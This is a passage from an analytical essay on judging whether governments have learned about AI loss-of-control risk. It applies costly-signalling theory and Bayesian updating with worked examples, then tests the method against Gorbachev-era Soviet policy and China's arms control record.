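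Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two types of signal, sunk costs and tied hands, differ in when the government bears the cost and in whether it does so in any case or only if it fails to do what it said. Combining these differences gives two more types. Installment costs are ones a government will bear in future whatever happens, and reducible costs are ones it bears now and can partly recover by keeping its word. For instance, a state that builds bomb shelters spends money at once and recovers part of the cost only if it fights.

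Most real signals mix the types. Quek's example is an American nuclear base on an ally's territory. Construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost, which he estimates at about $260 million a year for one such base. When the United States has only announced the base, it has not sunk anything yet. Similarly, a government that announces an AI testing institute has promised to pay salaries for years, and it may not keep the promise. Mobilising troops is Fearon's stock example of sinking costs, but *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) shows that it also ties hands, since a mobilised army is more likely to win. In models with only one type of cost, leaders never bluff, but in Slantchev's model they sometimes do.

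Observers may not use costly signals well. Quek's earlier *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016) reports experiments that randomly assigned high resolve to some senders. Those senders sank costs more often than the others, so the signal did contain information, but receivers did not give way as the senders expected. In the later experiments, a small sunk, installment or tied-hands cost was no more persuasive than a free statement, and only a large one made a difference. Reducible costs improved credibility even when they were low. These findings describe what convinced people in a laboratory, and an observer who follows the same instincts may be ignoring evidence.

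### The rule, with numbers

Bayes' rule gives a way to avoid that. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A 20 per cent chance that a government has learned means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. *Bayesian reasoning for qualitative replication analysis*, which applies the method to studies of climate politics, states the rule in this form:

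posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the observer's odds that the government has learned, before seeing the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the observer's odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the government has learned than if it has not. Levy doubted that Bayesian updating helps much to explain how governments learn, but here the rule is used to discipline the observer's judgment.

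The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose an observer starts with that 20 per cent chance, and the head of government then gives a speech about the danger of losing control of AI. The observer thinks a government that had learned would give such a speech with probability 0.9, and one that had not would give it with probability 0.6, to please an ally or to sound modern. Dividing 0.9 by 0.6 gives a ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the starting odds of 0.25 by this ratio gives odds of 0.375, which is a chance of about 27 per cent.

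Next, the government delays a profitable system built by a company it favours, because the system failed a test. The observer gives this a probability of 0.4 if the government has learned and 0.05 if it has not, so the likelihood ratio is 8. The odds that the government has learned rise from 0.375 to 3, which is a probability of 75 per cent.

| What the observer sees | Probability if the government has learned | Probability if it has not | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it has learned |
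|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | – | 20% |
| The speech | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| The speech, then the costly step | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 75% |
| The speech, then no costly step | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 19% |
| No speech at all | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 6% |

The same sums are easier to check with a thousand imaginary governments. Two hundred have learned, and 180 of these give the speech. Of the 800 that have not learned, 480 also give it. So 180 of the 660 governments that give the speech, or about 27 per cent, have learned. Among those 660, 72 that have learned and 24 that have not also take the costly step. So 72 of the 96 governments that do both, or 75 per cent, have learned.

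If the government does not take the costly step, the chance falls from 27 to about 19 per cent, slightly below the 20 per cent it stood at before the speech. But it should fall only if the government has had an occasion to take the step. If no system has failed a test, there has been none to delay, and the chance should stay at 27 per cent.

A speech is only weak evidence that a government has learned, but the lack of one is strong evidence that it hasn't, since nearly every government that had learned would give one. Taking the costly step is strong evidence of learning, while not taking it is only weak evidence against. An article in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014) describes both kinds of evidence. One is a test that a hypothesis has to pass to survive, and the other is a "smoking gun", which is enough to confirm it. Evidence in real cases rarely reaches either extreme. With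 the numbers above, 6 per cent of the governments that give no speech have still learned, and they may be silent because their officials are afraid of causing a panic.

The initial probability that a government has learned matters as much as the likelihood ratio. The textbook chapter *Bayesian Answers* explains that the more common an illness is, the more likely it is that a positive test comes from someone who has it. If few governments have ever changed their minds about a technology they were racing to build, most alarmed speeches will come from governments that have not changed theirs.

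### One decision, four speeches

Under the rule, an observer can multiply the ratios for several pieces of evidence only if each one adds something the earlier ones did not. Suppose that after the speech the foreign minister, the science minister and the ambassador to the United Nations say much the same thing. An observer who wrongly counts all four statements as separate evidence multiplies 0.25 by 1.5 four times, gets odds of about 1.27, and concludes there is a 56 per cent chance that the government has learned.

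If all four were reading from a text that one office had approved, the right figure is still 27 per cent. Once the head of government has spoken, the other three speeches are almost certain to follow whether or not anyone believes them, so each has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The observer should always ask how probable new evidence is given everything already seen, not how probable it would be alone.

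Treating repeated statements as independent evidence causes a larger error as the statements accumulate. Massimo Fuggetta notes in *Hume's Likelihood Ratios* that if every ratio is above 1, the odds tend to infinity, so inconclusive evidence can add up to practical certainty. This is sound reasoning when the pieces of evidence are independent, but a large press office can produce the same certainty by repetition. Five newspapers reporting the same briefing add to the problem.

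A speech by an official who isn't following the shared script counts for more. If the finance minister, who usually argues for speed, warns of the danger before the others do, an observer can treat the warning as separate evidence, though only partly, because colleagues talk to each other and share advisers.

### Where the reasoning can go wrong

A costly step shows that a government cares about something, but not what it cares about. The 24 imaginary governments that took the step without having learned must have had some other reason, such as a wish to damage the company or a lack of chips to run its system. A government that fears AI only in a rival's hands may spend billions on guarding its laboratories against theft. If a government that fears losing control of its own systems would be just as likely to do so, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, however much is spent. The 0.05 in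 the example is an average over all the governments that have not learned, so an observer who knows which alternative explanation fits the case should use a figure for that one.

A government that has learned may also be unable to act, as Andropov apparently was. A weak coalition might take the costly step with a probability of only 0.1 if it had learned and 0.0125 if it had not. If it takes the step, the likelihood ratio is still 8. If it doesn't, the probability that it has learned falls only from 27 to about 25 per cent, because the step was unlikely even if it had learned. An outsider who counted inaction as heavily against this coalition as against a secure government would be treating its weakness as evidence that it did not believe in the risk.

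An analyst has to estimate the probabilities. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, treat them as rational degrees of belief given limited information, so two reasonable people with different information may disagree. Small changes in the estimates matter. If a government that has not learned would take the costly step with probability 0.1 instead of 0.05, the ratio halves and the final figure falls from 75 to 60 per cent. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, respond to colleagues who doubted that the method is worth the trouble in qualitative research. Its main benefit for an outsider may be modest. Writing down the two probabilities forces an analyst to say what a government that had not learned would have done, which most commentary leaves out.

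Fairfield and Charman also suggest handling disagreements about the starting figure by showing readers how far the evidence should move them from wherever they start. The speech and the costly step together have a likelihood ratio of 12, so a sceptic who started at 5 per cent should now be at about 39 per cent, and someone who started at 50 per cent should be at about 92 per cent. The two still reach different figures, but they agree on how strong the evidence is.

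Real observers often don't update in this way. Yarhi-Milo found that decision-makers who already distrust an adversary tend to dismiss even its costly gestures as deception or a response to economic trouble. They also give too much weight to vivid impressions, especially from meeting leaders in person, and too little to dry material such as weapons counts and doctrinal manuals. She drew on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study British and American assessments in three periods. She did not ask whether the assessments were correct, so her evidence doesn't show how often observers judge well.

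Finally, a government that knows which signs outsiders look for can stage them. If observers announce that they will treat a delayed launch as proof of learning, governments that only want a good reputation have a new reason to delay one, preferably for a product with little demand. Suppose a government that has not learned now takes the costly step with probability 0.2 instead of 0.05. The ratio drops from 8 to 2, and the observer should be 43 per cent confident that the government has learned, instead of 75.

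States are more likely to stage signs of learning when the stakes are higher. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. Sunk costs would not help much, because an aggressive government would gain more than a restrained one from reassuring its rivals until the lead was secure, and so would accept costs at least as large. They add that a state's intentions can change when its officials are replaced or when power changes them, so even a sincere signal can be a poor guide to what the state will do in five years. They think regular diplomacy helps a little, because repeated contact gives rivals fresh, if noisy, evidence.

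How much a state gives up may mislead in the other direction as well. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) models a state that commits itself in advance to how it will signal. This state no longer needs an act burdensome enough to put off imitators, so it uses the least burdensome one available. Under some conditions, the state that takes no burdensome action is the more resolute one, which reverses the usual reading. This result comes from a formal model of deterrence, and governments seldom commit themselves so exactly. But it is a reason to find out what a government had said it would do before reading much into whether it took a particular step.

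### Questions to put to an indicator

These problems suggest what to ask about any sign that a government has learned.

A sign of learning should be judged first by how much the government gave up, relative to its resources. A sum that would strain a small country's budget may be negligible for a large one. Delay, embarrassment and lost allies count as well as money. What the government has already given up should be counted separately from what it has only promised.

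It also matters who bears the burden. Officials who impose a burdensome rule on foreign companies, their opponents' supporters or the next government have shown little about their own beliefs. An observer learns more if the rule hurts a ministry that the leader relies on or a firm that the leader has promoted. Companies also sometimes take precautions for their own reasons. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in a brief on AI and intentions that private firms lead much of the innovation in AI and that their incentives may differ from those of their home state. An observer should therefore not credit a government with precautions that its companies took unasked.

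A third question is whether the government can reverse the step, and how quickly. A leader can cancel an executive order in an afternoon, but a dismantled facility takes years to rebuild. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that membership of an international body can be a commitment that restrains a state later or a costly signal of what it wants now. A treaty that any member can leave at short notice does little to restrain its members. Reversible steps are still some evidence of learning, particularly if the government passes up good opportunities to reverse them.

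Outsiders also need to be able to check that the step happened. Shutting down a dangerous training run is a sacrifice, but a government can easily announce a shutdown without carrying it out, and nobody else can tell if they can't see the computers. The government may still have honest reasons for refusing inspectors, since CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023) warns of tensions between transparency, privacy and security. An uninspected step should therefore count only slightly as a sign of learning, and the refusal only slightly as a sign against it.

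The last question is whether a rival explanation predicts the same behavior equally well. If one does, the sign may count for little, even if the answers to all the other questions are good. A country that is short of chips might hold back a model after a bad test, at real expense and with inspectors watching, but the delay would not be evidence of what its government believes about AI risk, because the shortage could explain it equally well.

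## Two earlier judgments: Gorbachev's Soviet Union and China's arms control policy

In the second half of the 1980s, American officials argued about whether Mikhail Gorbachev had changed his mind about security or only wanted a rest from the arms race. Outsiders had a similar argument in the 1990s about China, which had begun to sign arms control treaties that its diplomats had attacked for years. Both groups had to choose a policy while the evidence was still coming in. We can now check some of the signs they relied on against later events.

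### What changed minds in Washington

Gorbachev called his approach to foreign policy "new thinking". According to Janice Gross Stein's *Political learning by doing* (1994), two Soviet specialists, Anatoliy Gromyko and Vladimir Lomeiko, had used the phrase first. The central claim of new thinking was that the Soviet Union could not make itself safe by frightening other countries. In October 1987 Vitaly Zhurkin and two colleagues argued in the magazine *New Times* that a state which relied only on weapons set its own security against everyone else's. This is a belief about cause and effect, so a government that adopted it would have learned something even by Haas's strict test. But a government that only wanted a pause in the arms race could have published the same article, so the article alone does not show that the Soviet government had learned.

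In 1985 and 1986, observers had little to go on besides Gorbachev's proposals. Yarhi-Milo, whose study of how officials judge adversaries includes Ronald Reagan's second term, does not count those proposals as costly. The costly moves came later. In 1987 Gorbachev accepted a treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) that required the Soviet Union to give up more missiles than the United States. In February 1988 he announced the withdrawal from Afghanistan, and during that year he began changing the Soviet political system.

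Reagan, his secretary of state George Shultz and his defence secretary Caspar Weinberger drew different conclusions from these events. In December 1985 Reagan thought Gorbachev was still pursuing traditional Soviet goals, and in 1986 he said he had no illusions about them. He began to reconsider in 1987, after Gorbachev accepted the American proposal on missiles. Two developments in 1988 persuaded both him and Shultz that Gorbachev's goals had changed. Soviet troops started to leave Afghanistan in May, which the two men took as the end of the Brezhnev Doctrine, Moscow's claim to a right to intervene wherever communist rule was in danger. In proposals for a Communist Party conference, Gorbachev also called for contested elections with secret ballots, term limits and independent judges. By the end of the Moscow summit that spring, Reagan was saying that his phrase "evil empire" belonged to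 "another time, another era".

Reagan also relied on evidence that the Soviet Union could produce with little sacrifice. He met Gorbachev at four summits, came to like him, and said so when he explained his change of view. He had privately given Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and when some of them received exit permits, he counted this among the "real deeds" he was seeing. The Soviet state gave up almost nothing by granting the permits. But neither man discussed the lists in public, so a leader who only wanted good publicity had little to gain by honouring them. The permits are therefore better evidence than such a small concession would usually be, though a leader who wanted to charm Reagan would also have granted them.

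Weinberger saw no sign of change in any of this. He wrote in 1990 that Gorbachev had given the United States exactly the missile treaty Reagan wanted, and that neither the treaty nor the Afghan withdrawal meant that Moscow had abandoned its aggressive designs. As late as 2002 he was pointing out that Gorbachev was still a committed Communist. Yarhi-Milo mentions several possible reasons for his certainty, including that he had spent much less time with Soviet leaders than Reagan and Shultz had. Someone who is nearly sure of an adversary's hostility may reasonably need a great deal of evidence to change his mind, but Weinberger treated Gorbachev's concessions as no evidence at all.

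In their joint reports, the National Intelligence Estimates, the intelligence agencies inferred what Moscow wanted mainly from what its forces could do. In the estimates of 1985 to 1987, they judged that Gorbachev wanted a thaw so that the West would spend less on defence, and in a special estimate in 1986 they gave his main motive as concern about Reagan's planned missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative. They did not revise their view of Soviet aims until the middle of 1989, about a year after Reagan and Shultz did, and then only in part. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell, they issued an estimate that still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

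This method detects change late, because a leader who changes his mind in 1987 will still have nearly the same tanks in 1988. The agencies had also overestimated Soviet strategic forces and defence spending, and by April 1986 the CIA's office of Soviet analysis was worried that the projections were inflated. Since analysts took large forces as a sign of hostile aims, overestimating the arsenal also led them to misjudge Soviet intentions.

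Trusting impressions from personal meetings worked for Reagan, but Yarhi-Milo's British case shows how it can mislead a leader. Neville Chamberlain met Adolf Hitler three times in September 1938 and came away thinking him "a man who could be relied upon". He believed Hitler's private assurance that Germany did not want the rest of Czechoslovakia, and held to this view until German troops occupied Prague the following March. Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had concluded by the middle of 1934 that Hitler meant to overturn the order in Eastern Europe, and soon. He based this on Germany's past conduct, Hitler's writings and what German schools and broadcasters were telling Germans.

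Reagan and Chamberlain both relied on personal impressions, and only Reagan was right. Reagan also had a treaty and a troop withdrawal that supported his impressions. Chamberlain had to explain away Hitler's record of broken promises, as some of his own ministers told him.

### Half a million troops

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations General Assembly that the Soviet Union would unilaterally cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years, without waiting for the negotiations on conventional forces that diplomats were preparing in Vienna. According to the text in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Address* (1988), he also promised to withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe by 1991. He said that ideology should no longer govern relations between states, but that his country was not giving up its own convictions.

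The National Security Archive (2018), a research institute that has published CIA estimates from before and after the speech, stresses that the announcement surprised American officials. It was consistent with two accounts of Gorbachev's motives. He might have come to believe that a huge army facing West Germany made his own country less safe. Or he might have wanted a breathing space for the Soviet economy to recover and pay for a stronger army later.

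*Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, set out doubts about the reduction. The Soviet forces numbered about 5.1 million, so they would shrink by about a tenth and still be more than twice the size of the American forces. The supply of young men fit for service was also falling, so an army of that size would have been hard to maintain anyway. The significance of the reduction also depended on whether Gorbachev disbanded combat-ready units or construction brigades.

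Some of these questions had partial answers at the time. *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*, a commentary in the Los Angeles Times, compared Gorbachev's promise with public data on where the Soviet army kept its units. He had offered to remove 50,000 of the roughly 500,000 soldiers stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, or a tenth. But the six tank divisions he promised to withdraw were more than 40 per cent of the army's tank divisions in Eastern Europe. He also promised to withdraw assault crossing units, which an army needs to attack across rivers. A shortage of recruits would explain a smaller army, but it explains less well why the cuts fell so heavily on the units an attacker would need most.

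This made the breakdown of the cuts more informative than the headline total. A government seeking a breathing space could still have made the offer, since it could rebuild tank divisions once it had the money. In December 1988 the cuts were also still only a promise. Reagan told reporters that history would regard them as significant if Gorbachev carried them out "speedily and in full", according to a report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive. The intelligence agencies did not change their assessment of Soviet military strength until late 1989, after the first withdrawals.

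### The deeds that Bush asked for

George H. W. Bush became president in January 1989, and his administration reopened a question that Reagan thought he had settled. Its members disagreed about Gorbachev, according to the Center for History and New Media's introduction to *National Security Directive 23*, which eventually set out Bush's Soviet policy. They had more evidence than Reagan had in the spring of 1988 but were less convinced. Much of what Reagan knew about Gorbachev came from meeting him in person, and he could not pass that on to his successor in writing.

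On 12 May 1989, at Texas A&M University, Bush described what the Soviet Union would have to do to convince him. According to The National Interest's *George Bush and the Spring of 1989*, he offered to bring it into "the community of nations" if it reduced its arms, tore down the Iron Curtain, stopped meddling in the Third World, allowed more human rights and pluralism, and helped to fight the drug trade and environmental damage. The Los Angeles Times (1989) quoted him as saying that "promises are never enough". He also revived President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal, under which each side could fly unarmed aircraft over the other's territory to observe its forces.

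Naming the tests beforehand was useful because it made it harder for either side to reinterpret the results. Almost any Soviet government could have joined a campaign against drugs. Open Skies was a better test, since a state preparing an attack would lose more by letting in the aircraft than a state with little to hide. Freer emigration would also have been a good test, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Highlights of Bush Speech*, Bush offered a reward for it. He would ask Congress to waive the Jackson-Vanik amendment, which denied the Soviet Union normal trade terms. That gave even a government whose beliefs had not changed a reason to let people go.

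The demand for deeper military cuts was a weak test of what Gorbachev believed. On 23 May he offered further limits on Soviet forces. The next day Bush called the offer welcome but "not enough" to remove the Warsaw Pact's advantage over NATO, and challenged Gorbachev to "open the ledger" on military spending, as the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported. An American president had good reason to want fewer Soviet tanks whatever Gorbachev believed, and Gorbachev could have learned everything Bush hoped and still faced generals who would not give them up.

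A test can also fail because its signal, however clear, comes too late. Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin, wrote in July 1937 that he would be disinclined to believe Germany had aggressive intentions against Britain unless it went back on the naval agreement of 1935. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939, a month after he had taken Prague.

Removing the Iron Curtain was the best of Bush's tests, because Moscow would lose its hold on Eastern Europe and could not easily regain it. Communist governments lost power across the region in the second half of 1989. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November, within six months of Bush setting the test, and the Soviet troops stationed nearby did not intervene. A leader who wanted only a breathing space would have had strong reasons to keep the buffer that his predecessors had sent tanks to hold in 1956 and 1968.

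In *A Whole Europe, a Free Europe*, a speech in Mainz on 31 May, Bush (1989) had suggested that the Eastern leaders' motives might become unimportant. Whatever their motivation, he said, they were "unleashing a force they will find difficult to channel or control". A government may begin a reform for tactical reasons and then find that it can't stop it, in which case an outsider could rely on the change without knowing what had caused it.

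### Decline, succession or learning

None of this establishes that Gorbachev acted because he had learned. The most common alternative explanation is that the Soviet Union was falling behind economically and could not afford its empire, so any leader would have retreated, whatever he believed. Stein answers that a shift in the balance of power does not determine how a government will respond to it. Yuri Andropov had governed the same troubled economy, and his government walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles when NATO began to deploy its own. Stein raises the same objection to the argument that a younger generation had taken over, because a change of generation explains why there were new leaders but not which of several policies they would choose.

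Stein argues that Gorbachev learned about security by trial and error, a process she calls learning by doing. He had few fixed opinions on the subject when he took office, so he listened to experts. He was also highly motivated to learn, because his reforms at home depended on better relations abroad. He tried something, saw how the West reacted, and revised his ideas before trying again.

If she is right, part of the disagreement in Washington was about when Gorbachev's beliefs changed. When a leader learns by doing, some of his actions come before the beliefs that would justify them. Analysts who thought the proposals of 1985 and 1986 were tactical may have been right at the time, and wrong only to repeat that judgment in 1988. An outsider therefore has to keep reassessing whether a leader's beliefs have changed.

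Her account also complicates the claim that Gorbachev's new ideas were a product of necessity. He needed a calm world, which gave him a reason to look for a theory of security that would permit one, but people often come to hold beliefs they first found convenient. Nobody can know whether he would have kept his new ideas once the need had passed, because the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, while the economic pressure was still severe.

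There is little evidence about what Gorbachev himself thought. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger scored his speeches for the complexity of their reasoning and classed him as a traditionalist until March 1985 and an ardent reformer from then on, which looks like a conversion in the month he took power. Stein rejects the early scores because an ambitious Soviet politician could not speak freely before he reached the top. Her own account draws on an interview Gorbachev gave her in April 1993, more than a year after he left office, and a retired statesman has an interest in describing his career as a process of learning.

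Jeffrey Checkel's 1993 article *Ideas, Institutions, and the Gorbachev Foreign Policy Revolution* is less about any one person's mind than about how specialists gained influence. Like Mendelson on Afghanistan, Checkel holds that the specialists had the ideas long before they had influence, because in such a centralised state they needed a leader who was looking for solutions. The problems Gorbachev inherited opened a "policy window", and specialists who had ideas and access to him used it. Outsiders can look for this kind of access, since they can often see who has started to advise a leader.

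Stein's and Checkel's accounts are compatible, because Gorbachev could have learned from the specialists he promoted. But they lead to different expectations about whether the change would last. If it rested on Gorbachev's own experience, removing him could have reversed it, but it might have outlasted him if institutes and ministries had taken up the ideas. Observers in 1989 who worried that hardliners would overthrow Gorbachev were right to ask how far the new thinking had spread beyond his circle, and the attempted coup of August 1991 showed that some of the most senior men in the state did not share it.

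### China signs

China's arms control policy changed more slowly than Soviet policy, and without a dramatic speech. In the early 1980s Chinese firms sold nuclear equipment and material abroad without international safeguards, and China directly and extensively helped Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. Later in the decade Chinese firms sold missiles to customers in the Middle East, South Asia and North Africa. China then joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in 1996 and ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. In a 1996 article, *Learning versus Adaptation*, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston asked which of the two explained the change.

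If Chinese leaders had learned, they had come to think that the spread of weapons, or an unrestrained arms race, endangered China too. If they had adapted, they still thought that a state's safety depended on its own strength, but had found that staying outside the treaties was increasingly harmful to China. China would have signed the treaties in either case. The two explanations differ in what they imply China would do when a treaty restricted something it valued, or when nobody was pressing it.

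The test ban is the most informative case because it affected China's own arsenal. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, call it the first time China agreed in a multilateral treaty to cap its own weapons under verifiable conditions. China had carried out fewer tests than any other declared nuclear power, so a ban would leave it with the least data for designing new warheads. Its military scientists had deep reservations. In the negotiations, its diplomats dropped their demand for an exemption for "peaceful" nuclear explosions. They also made concessions on verification, although they had feared that countries with better satellites and sensors would use their own intelligence to demand inspections in China.

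These concessions were real, and an observer who looked only at them might have concluded that China had learned. Gill and Medeiros describe the pressure behind them. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had each stopped testing by September 1992. After France finished its last series in January 1996, China was the only country still testing nuclear weapons while negotiators in Geneva worked on a test ban. Japan suspended its grant aid after a Chinese test in May 1995 and restored it in March 1997, after China had stopped testing and signed the test ban treaty. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie near the Lop Nor test site, sent formal protests.

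China's timetable fits the same explanation. It finished its planned tests in July 1996, announced a moratorium that month, and signed the treaty in September. The official statement described the decision as partly a response to the appeals of states without nuclear weapons. Stopping halfway through the series, while China still wanted to learn something from the tests, would have been stronger evidence of a changed belief. Like the United States, China has not ratified the treaty.

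China gave up less by being open about its armed forces, and its openness was more conditional. In August 1995 the members of the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security meeting of Asian and Pacific states, encouraged each other to publish statements of defence policy. Three months later China issued a 34-page white paper on arms control, most of which repeated what it had already published. China had also been reporting its arms imports and exports every year to a United Nations register. It stopped in protest when the United States listed its own arms sales to Taiwan there, and submitted no figures for 1997 or 1998. An official who thought that secrecy made war more likely would have had a reason to keep reporting despite the dispute.

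### What American pressure bought

Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, concluded from twenty years of negotiations over exports that American incentives and penalties had done much to change Chinese policy. In his account, US diplomats made Chinese officials aware of the issue, encouraged them to join treaties, and coerced them into complying strictly with some of their promises. American pressure also prompted China to write its commitments into export regulations and helped create a community of Chinese specialists.

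Medeiros describes China's path as a series of steps. China accepted the principles, joined the agreements and limited its exports, complied more fully, wrote rules to enforce its commitments, and then supported international efforts to strengthen them. The steps help us track behaviour, but a government that is only responding to pressure could take any of them. Even the export regulations, which look like institutionalisation, could be the easiest way to keep Washington satisfied.

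The difference between nuclear and missile exports is more informative. American policy worked much better on nuclear exports than on missile exports. By the early 2000s, China's nuclear exports were few, under safeguards, and limited to goods with both civilian and military uses. China had narrowed its missile trade too, but its firms were still substantially helping missile programmes in Pakistan and Iran. The American government was pressing China in both areas, so pressure alone can't explain the difference. Medeiros points to three conditions inside China: how far officials accepted the norm, whether the bureaucracy could carry out a commitment, and how high a priority the issue was in foreign policy.

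The first condition leaves room for some learning about nuclear weapons. But the nuclear treaty had almost universal membership, while the missile technology agreement was an informal arrangement among a few supplier countries, and China had not helped to write it. A government that cared only about its reputation would therefore also have kept its nuclear promise more carefully than its missile promise.

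Medeiros also reports a finding that is harder to reconcile with learning. Chinese officials widely regarded some of their non-proliferation pledges as political commitments, tied to the general state of relations with the United States. China became less willing to support arms control when Washington pursued missile defences that Beijing saw as a threat to its security. But the danger from a nuclear-armed neighbour, or from missiles in the Middle East, does not depend on whether the United States is building interceptors. Officials who had come to fear that danger might still use the pledges as leverage when relations were bad, but would be reluctant to do so often. Medeiros concluded in 2002 that China might go back on some of its promises.

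In a separate article on doctrine, Johnston examined what Chinese strategists were writing for each other. He argued that some of them had developed a theory of "limited deterrence", which called for more weapons of several kinds and could move China from simple retaliation towards fighting a limited nuclear war. If he was right, some of China's military thinkers were becoming more ambitious while its diplomats were signing treaties.

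Hua (1998), in *China's Strategic Missile Programs*, objected that Johnston had treated a minority view as representative. He cited the reduction of the army by a million men, military budgets that had lagged behind inflation, and guidelines issued in 1993 by General Liu Huaqing, China's highest-ranking officer, that put economic development first. Hua worked at an institute of the state aerospace corporation, so he was not neutral, but he was right that a few published strategists may not represent a government. His evidence is also ambiguous. He describes the governing principle as acting according to one's ability, and a government that builds few missiles on that principle may build many once it can afford to.

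An article from the same period, *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization*, estimated that China already had the technical capacity to double or triple its nuclear forces. Whether it did so would depend on doctrine, resources, its arms control commitments and American decisions. In the 2020s, when China was far richer and faced more advanced American defences, it began to expand its arsenal quickly. This fits the view that its earlier restraint owed more to circumstances than to conviction, but the evidence is not decisive because China's leaders had also changed.

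### Copying, conforming and being convinced

In his later work, Johnston no longer treated learning and adaptation as the only two possibilities. *Social States* examines three ways that taking part in international institutions might change a government's behavior, and traces them through the attitudes of Chinese diplomats at the Conference on Disarmament, in the test ban talks, under the Convention on Conventional Weapons and in the ASEAN Regional Forum.

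Newcomers who are unsure how to behave may copy the people around them, which Johnston calls mimicking. For example, a state that has just joined a disarmament conference might set up a disarmament office because the other members have one. Under social influence, diplomats go along with the group because they want its approval or would be ashamed to be the only one to refuse, but they may privately think what they thought before. Persuasion changes what they think, so it is the only one of the three that counts as learning in the sense used here, although all three can produce the same vote.

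In a 2001 article, Johnston noted that scholars had neglected these processes partly because changes in interests and preferences are hard to observe. The test ban shows this difficulty. Social influence would need China to be isolated, and it was, as the last country still testing. Gill and Medeiros give its international image as a main reason for the decision. But Japan was withholding money at the same time, so China would have signed whether it was protecting its reputation or its aid. Johnston also questioned the usual view of how large a negotiating group should be. If states are responding to shame, a large group may be an advantage, even though it slows bargaining.

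It matters more to an outsider whether copying and conforming can lead to conviction, and one way they might is through the staff a government employs. A government that wants to take part in technical talks needs people who understand them, and those people spend years reading the literature and meeting foreign colleagues. Medeiros found that China's arms control specialists, who barely existed as a group in 1980, helped to shape its commitments as well as carry them out. In 1997 the Foreign Ministry set up a department solely for arms control and disarmament. A government may have created specialist posts to keep up appearances and later found that the people in them argued for the treaties in internal debates. But this is a reason to expect learning in only one part of the government. The military scientists who opposed the test ban had not changed their minds, and the Foreign Ministry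 did not control the missile firms.

The other route needs no change of belief, because a government that has used certain language for long enough may find it awkward to act against it. China had called for nuclear disarmament for decades, when doing so required nothing of it. In 1996 it faced a treaty that nearly all the developing countries and the other nuclear powers supported, and Gill and Medeiros judge that it was compelled to live up to its own rhetoric.

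India shows that past statements don't always bind a government. Its prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for an end to nuclear testing in 1954, and Indian diplomats repeated the demand for decades. Yet in 1996 India blocked the test ban treaty at the Conference on Disarmament and refused to sign it, objecting on principle that it did not commit the existing nuclear powers to disarm. Two years later India tested nuclear weapons. Past statements bind a government more tightly when it has no respectable reason to depart from them and when it cares about the audience that remembers them.

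### Which signs held up

In the Soviet case, the best early signs were steps that Gorbachev could not easily reverse and would not have needed to take if he had only wanted a pause. Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan about eighteen months before the Berlin Wall opened, and the party conference took up his political reforms soon after the withdrawal began. Reagan and Shultz rightly gave both a good deal of weight. Gorbachev's speech at the United Nations, eleven months before the Wall opened, was a good sign mainly because of the units he chose to withdraw. Weapons counts were the last to reflect the change in Soviet policy.

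The early evidence from China helped predict its behaviour but was a poor guide to its beliefs. China has announced no nuclear test since July 1996, so anyone who expected restraint because it had signed the test ban treaty was right about testing. Its missile exports and lapsed reports to the arms register were better evidence of why it was restraining itself. By the end of the 1990s, both suggested that its cooperation had limits and that a dispute with Washington could interrupt it.

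Even for Gorbachev, a good prediction does not settle what he believed, because no one saw what he would have done with a healthy economy and a weaker opponent. American observers were also partly seeing responses to American policy. Bush offered trade terms in return for freer emigration, and American diplomats spent two decades rewarding and punishing China for its export policy.

Both cases are famous because policy changed a great deal, so they cannot give an observer the prior odds that new language will lead to new conduct. Estimating those odds fairly would also require cases in which governments made a promising speech and then did nothing, and historians write fewer articles about those.

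The beliefs in both cases also differed from a fear of losing control of AI. Gorbachev came to see that Soviet forces alarmed the West and that this alarm made the Soviet Union less safe. Chinese officials weighed how weapons in other countries' hands would affect their region and how refusing arms control would affect their reputation. Neither government had to conclude that it might lose control of its own technology. Leaders can learn through bargaining that a rival is less hostile than they feared, but they cannot learn from a rival's concessions whether their own AI systems are under control.

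## What leaders say

Speeches are the easiest evidence to collect about what a government thinks of AI. In the worked example above, a speech about loss of control moved a doubtful observer only from 20 to 27 per cent. That figure was an average, and some speeches are much harder than others to give without believing them. To identify those speeches, an observer has to examine what the speaker claims about the danger, not just the vocabulary.

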